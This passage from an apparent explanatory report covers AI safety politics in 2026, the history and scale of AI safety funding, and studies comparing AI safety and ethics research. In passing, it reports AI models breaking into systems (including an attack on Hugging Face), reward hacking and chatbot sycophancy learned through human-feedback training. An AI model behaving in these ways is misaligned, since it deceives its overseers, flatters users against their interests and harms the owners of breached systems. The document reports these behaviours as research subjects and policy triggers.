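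Places with similar levels of fear about AI have different laws, so public opinion alone does not explain AI policy. Opinion did matter in the elections of November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that some of the winners see the result as a mandate to act against technology companies.

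The midterms were not a vote about extinction, however. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) makes a similar point more sceptically. The AI measures on the ballot concerned data centres, and 21 of those measures were in Ohio. Someone who objects to a noisy building that uses a lot of electricity may have no opinion about whether AI will escape human control.

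The case that experts and their funders influenced policy is stronger where a text exists. An advocacy group helped to write SB 1047, and experts advised Newsom before he signed its successor, which New York and Illinois then adapted. Von der Leyen and Sunak both repeated a sentence that experts had signed. Without these people, politicians worried about catastrophe would have known much less about what to put in a law.

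But spending by one side prompts spending by the other. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, a group funded by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others who want stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the elections. Leading the Future, which is backed by Andreessen and wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author. He lost, although the other side spent only $8 million against him.

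Incidents best explain when politicians acted in the second half of 2026. The accord and the reasons given by Sanders's office both refer to models breaking into systems. Baker Botts also connects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies with the summer's breaches. Deaths had a similar effect on California's chatbot law. But no disaster came before Bletchley or SB 1047, and the three state laws on catastrophic risk were in place before the Hugging Face attack.

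Experts probably shaped most of what the catastrophe laws contain, while incidents often determined when politicians took an interest. Public opinion seems to have mattered mainly by making it safer to vote for rules that others had already written. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, which is hard to imagine if voters had thought of AI safety as a fringe concern. This judgement rests on a small number of cases, and an incident that killed many people could quickly change the balance between these influences.

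### Why majorities for a slowdown haven't produced a federal law

Most Americans polled by Quinnipiac in September wanted AI development to at least slow down. Senator Chris Van Hollen told Common Dreams that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards. Yet the only national agreement that month was voluntary.

The constitution is a large part of the explanation. A federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Opponents can block a bill at any one of these stages. As NDTV Profit points out, a group that wants no law therefore gets more from its access to politicians than a group that wants one. Trump has also rejected broad federal regulation, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

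Few voters put AI among their two most important issues, so a senator who blocks an AI bill will probably lose fewer votes over it than over food prices. People who tell pollsters they want a slowdown may also disagree on what a bill should do, because some support a ban on superintelligence, some want independent tests, and others mainly want the data centre built somewhere else.

States have fewer obstacles to passing laws, and often one party controls the whole government. Their laws also affect developers elsewhere, because any large developer that wants customers in a state has to comply. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people, but lawmakers quoted by WTOP estimate that they make up 40% of its AI market. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the state's House passed it, the company published its own safety framework to match the three states'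 requirements, according to Mondaq. Companies can accept such laws partly because the laws require reports and audits rather than a slowdown.

The industry would still prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address catastrophic risks but stop states from regulating model development for three years. Both sides would gain something, though people who want strict laws might lose more than they gained.

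The new Congress may offer better terms. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed that federal rules set a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the incoming majorities have promised federal action on AI. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The audits and incident reports that states already require of companies have a much better chance of becoming federal law than Sanders's ban.

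## How fear shaped what researchers study

In October 2014, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015, four days after CSER announced the first open letter, he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and that he agreed with them. Musk's fear predated the letter, but the letter probably showed him that respected scientists wanted to do the research.

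### From $7 million to hundreds of millions

Most of Musk's money was for technical research, and the rest was for subjects such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015). Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. One team planned to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values, but others worked on AI that explains its decisions or on the economic effects of AI. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The film *Terminator Genisys* came out the same week, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

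Even small grants could contribute to later research. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that the group had received $49,310, which helped to pay for one part-time researcher. Eight years later, AI Impacts ran its large survey of AI researchers.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It believed AI might match people at many kinds of thinking within the century, with a risk of misuse or catastrophic accidents. It also acknowledged that the research might turn out to be useless and that attention to the subject might provoke bad regulation. Some strong applicants had withdrawn, perhaps partly because the grants were small, and this may have left too few projects on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of the advisers who read the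 applications.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of donors compiled in 2026, estimates that the organisation gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as the other ten funders listed combined. The bulletin expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. These are rough figures based on public information. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many researchers their first grant, paid out just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

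Governments and AI companies joined in after 2022, often giving loss of control as a reason.

| Programme | Money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | About $7 million | Gaining AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls |
| OpenAI's "superalignment" team, 2023 | A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, plus $10 million in outside grants | Controlling superintelligence, which might disempower humanity or cause its extinction |
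| UK institute's systemic safety grants, 2024 | £8.5 million | Protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| UK institute's Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million at launch | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $400 million (estimate) | Reducing risks from misuse, accidents and loss of control |

The purpose in the last row comes from a copy of Coefficient Giving's own page kept by Longterm Wiki.

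The amounts companies announce are a poor guide to what they spend. OpenAI broke up its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety teams, so outsiders can't compare their spending with Coefficient Giving's.

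### The community behind the money

Fear explains Musk's donation, but a field also needs people who want to work in it. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field recruits and keeps them, looking at four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary but typical student who joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes careers advice from the same community and ends up building language models at a technology company. In her spare time, she reads safety research on the community's forums. People who mostly agree with one another have therefore taught her what to worry about, what counts as evidence and where to work. They argue that recruiting and research reinforce each other in this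 way, and that ideas from effective altruism and longtermism hold the community together.

Money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX helped the AI safety research community grow quickly in 2022, until FTX went bankrupt that November. The community survived losing this major donor, which suggests that it didn't depend on money alone.

This is a good account of how a belief can spread among clever people without much outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by working outside it, but may also have lost some of its strengths. However, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't examine the AI ethics community in the same depth, and researchers who study biased algorithms also have their own conferences, mentors and funders. The study therefore can't show that safety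 researchers are unusually closed to criticism, and it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

### How much safety research is about extinction?

Even in 2020, five years after Musk's grants, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. Much of the thinking on the subject was still informal or didn't mention existential risk by name.

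*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) checked this more systematically. The researchers searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, produced 2,783 candidates, of which 383 met their criteria.

The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, for example how to train a program to recognise images when some labels are wrong. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers that directly discuss existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) says "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of making AI safer.

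The search terms partly explain this result. The 383 papers could include one on making a classifier more robust to mislabelled photographs, even if the engineer who wrote it has never thought of herself as an AI safety researcher. A researcher who fears extinction may publish a paper about correcting an agent's goals without mentioning that fear. The review also left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, and much of the discussion of extinction takes place there. Bareis and colleagues had the opposite problem because they searched for "existential risk", so neither review measures what safety researchers fear.

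Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* offers more direct evidence, from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The results suggest that existential risk isn't their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

### Safety and ethics researchers

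Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms such as biased decisions and lost privacy, while those in AI safety mostly study how to make systems reliable and keep them under control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Based on their keywords, 2,874 of these were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both. The study then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

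By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between researchers in the two fields, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people who could easily be lost.

The division is real but less extreme than these figures suggest. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 1% still appeared on 52.9% of the chains. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, as in many fields. By the keyword test, just over half of the network's 4,564 authors had a mixed record. Researchers can also read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

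AI ethics and AI safety research seem to be growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers collected up to July 2025. Ethics papers were most often about discrimination, and safety papers about badly specified or badly tested systems. But the abstracts have become more alike over time, mainly because the language of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that some of this may be superficial, because researchers who use the same chatbots to polish their writing will sound more alike.

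### Dehumanisation as a research subject

Researchers were studying several of the concerns behind the fear of dehumanisation before the alarm about AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated plants lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails, and Sherry Turkle was already studying people's attachment to computers. Doctors who become worse at finding growths on their own after using AI are a new example of the same loss of skill.

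Chatbots gave psychologists and AI companies a reason to study dependence on a much larger scale. The father's worries now fall partly under ethics and partly under safety. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification, emotional over-reliance on AI is one of 60 ethics risks, because it harms the user. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, is one of 56 safety risks, because the system is pursuing something its designers didn't intend. The loan applicant's complaint belongs almost entirely to ethics, since safety researchers rarely study people's inability to challenge automated decisions.

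Disempowerment became a research topic largely through people who already worried about extinction. David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES in 2020 and *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. Two of his co-authors on the later paper then helped Anthropic look for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. In this case, fear of catastrophe drew researchers towards the everyday effects of AI, contrary to the distraction claim.

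This research has more varied funders than work on loss of control does. The European Commission and a Japanese science agency funded the Polish colonoscopy study, while OpenAI staff worked with MIT on the month-long trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, a fifth of what it had offered two years earlier for research on controlling superintelligence. Of the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, only the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, lists AI's impact on young people among its aims.

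AI companies have a conflict of interest when they fund studies of their own products, but they hold the conversation records that researchers need. An independent donor could pay for a long trial in schools, though the researchers would still need a company's help to see pupils' conversations with chatbots.

It's hard to say how much research there is on dependence compared with loss of control. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's two collections, work on control is more prominent. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is one of the main subjects in its category, while emotional over-reliance isn't. But their ethics papers come from only two conferences, and studies of skills and loneliness often appear in journals of medicine, psychology or education. A fair comparison would include those journals and would probably show a smaller gap.

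### Did the alarm distort research or prepare it?

Critics think fear of extinction drew researchers and funding towards speculative problems. Kasirzadeh argues that a focus on extinction becomes harmful when it displaces other kinds of research, although she considers existential risk a legitimate subject and has written about it.

Critics have a good example in the 2015 superintelligence project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Researchers there mostly worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners rather than the neural networks that companies went on to build. In January 2024 the institute said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. The institute's money might have done more good if spent on studying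 neural networks.

But this was one project of 37, and research on new problems often fails. There is also little sign that safety research has displaced research on ethics. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of papers on each, though their sample includes two conferences largely devoted to ethics, which helps even out the numbers. A stronger version of the criticism is that when one foundation gives most of the philanthropic money, its staff's beliefs about AI can shape a whole field, and researchers who disagree with its priorities have few other places to apply.

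The best example on the other side is a method for training AI from human feedback. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought that early work on how AI might learn what people value could prove useful later, and mentioned projects led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind repeatedly asked people to choose the better of two short video clips of a simulated robot. They trained one program to predict these choices and used its predictions to train the robot. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written down what a good backflip was. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make its language models, including the one behind ChatGPT, follow instructions.

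The grant records don't show that the 2015 money paid for the 2017 experiment, and other researchers had already trained programs from human feedback. Someone would probably have applied the method to chatbots eventually, because it makes them much more useful. Still, people who worried about advanced AI developed the method years before chatbots were good enough to sell.

Testing for dangerous behaviour is a clearer case, because companies had less commercial reason to fund it. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, began as a team at a non-profit that Christiano founded to work on alignment. By the time of the attack, its researchers had spent several years studying what AI agents can do without human guidance. This supports the view that some of the money given out of alarm built skills people later needed, though it doesn't show that the money was well spent overall.

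Training from human feedback can also teach a chatbot to flatter its users. Researchers who wanted machines to do what people really want therefore helped create one of the problems that now worry the father.
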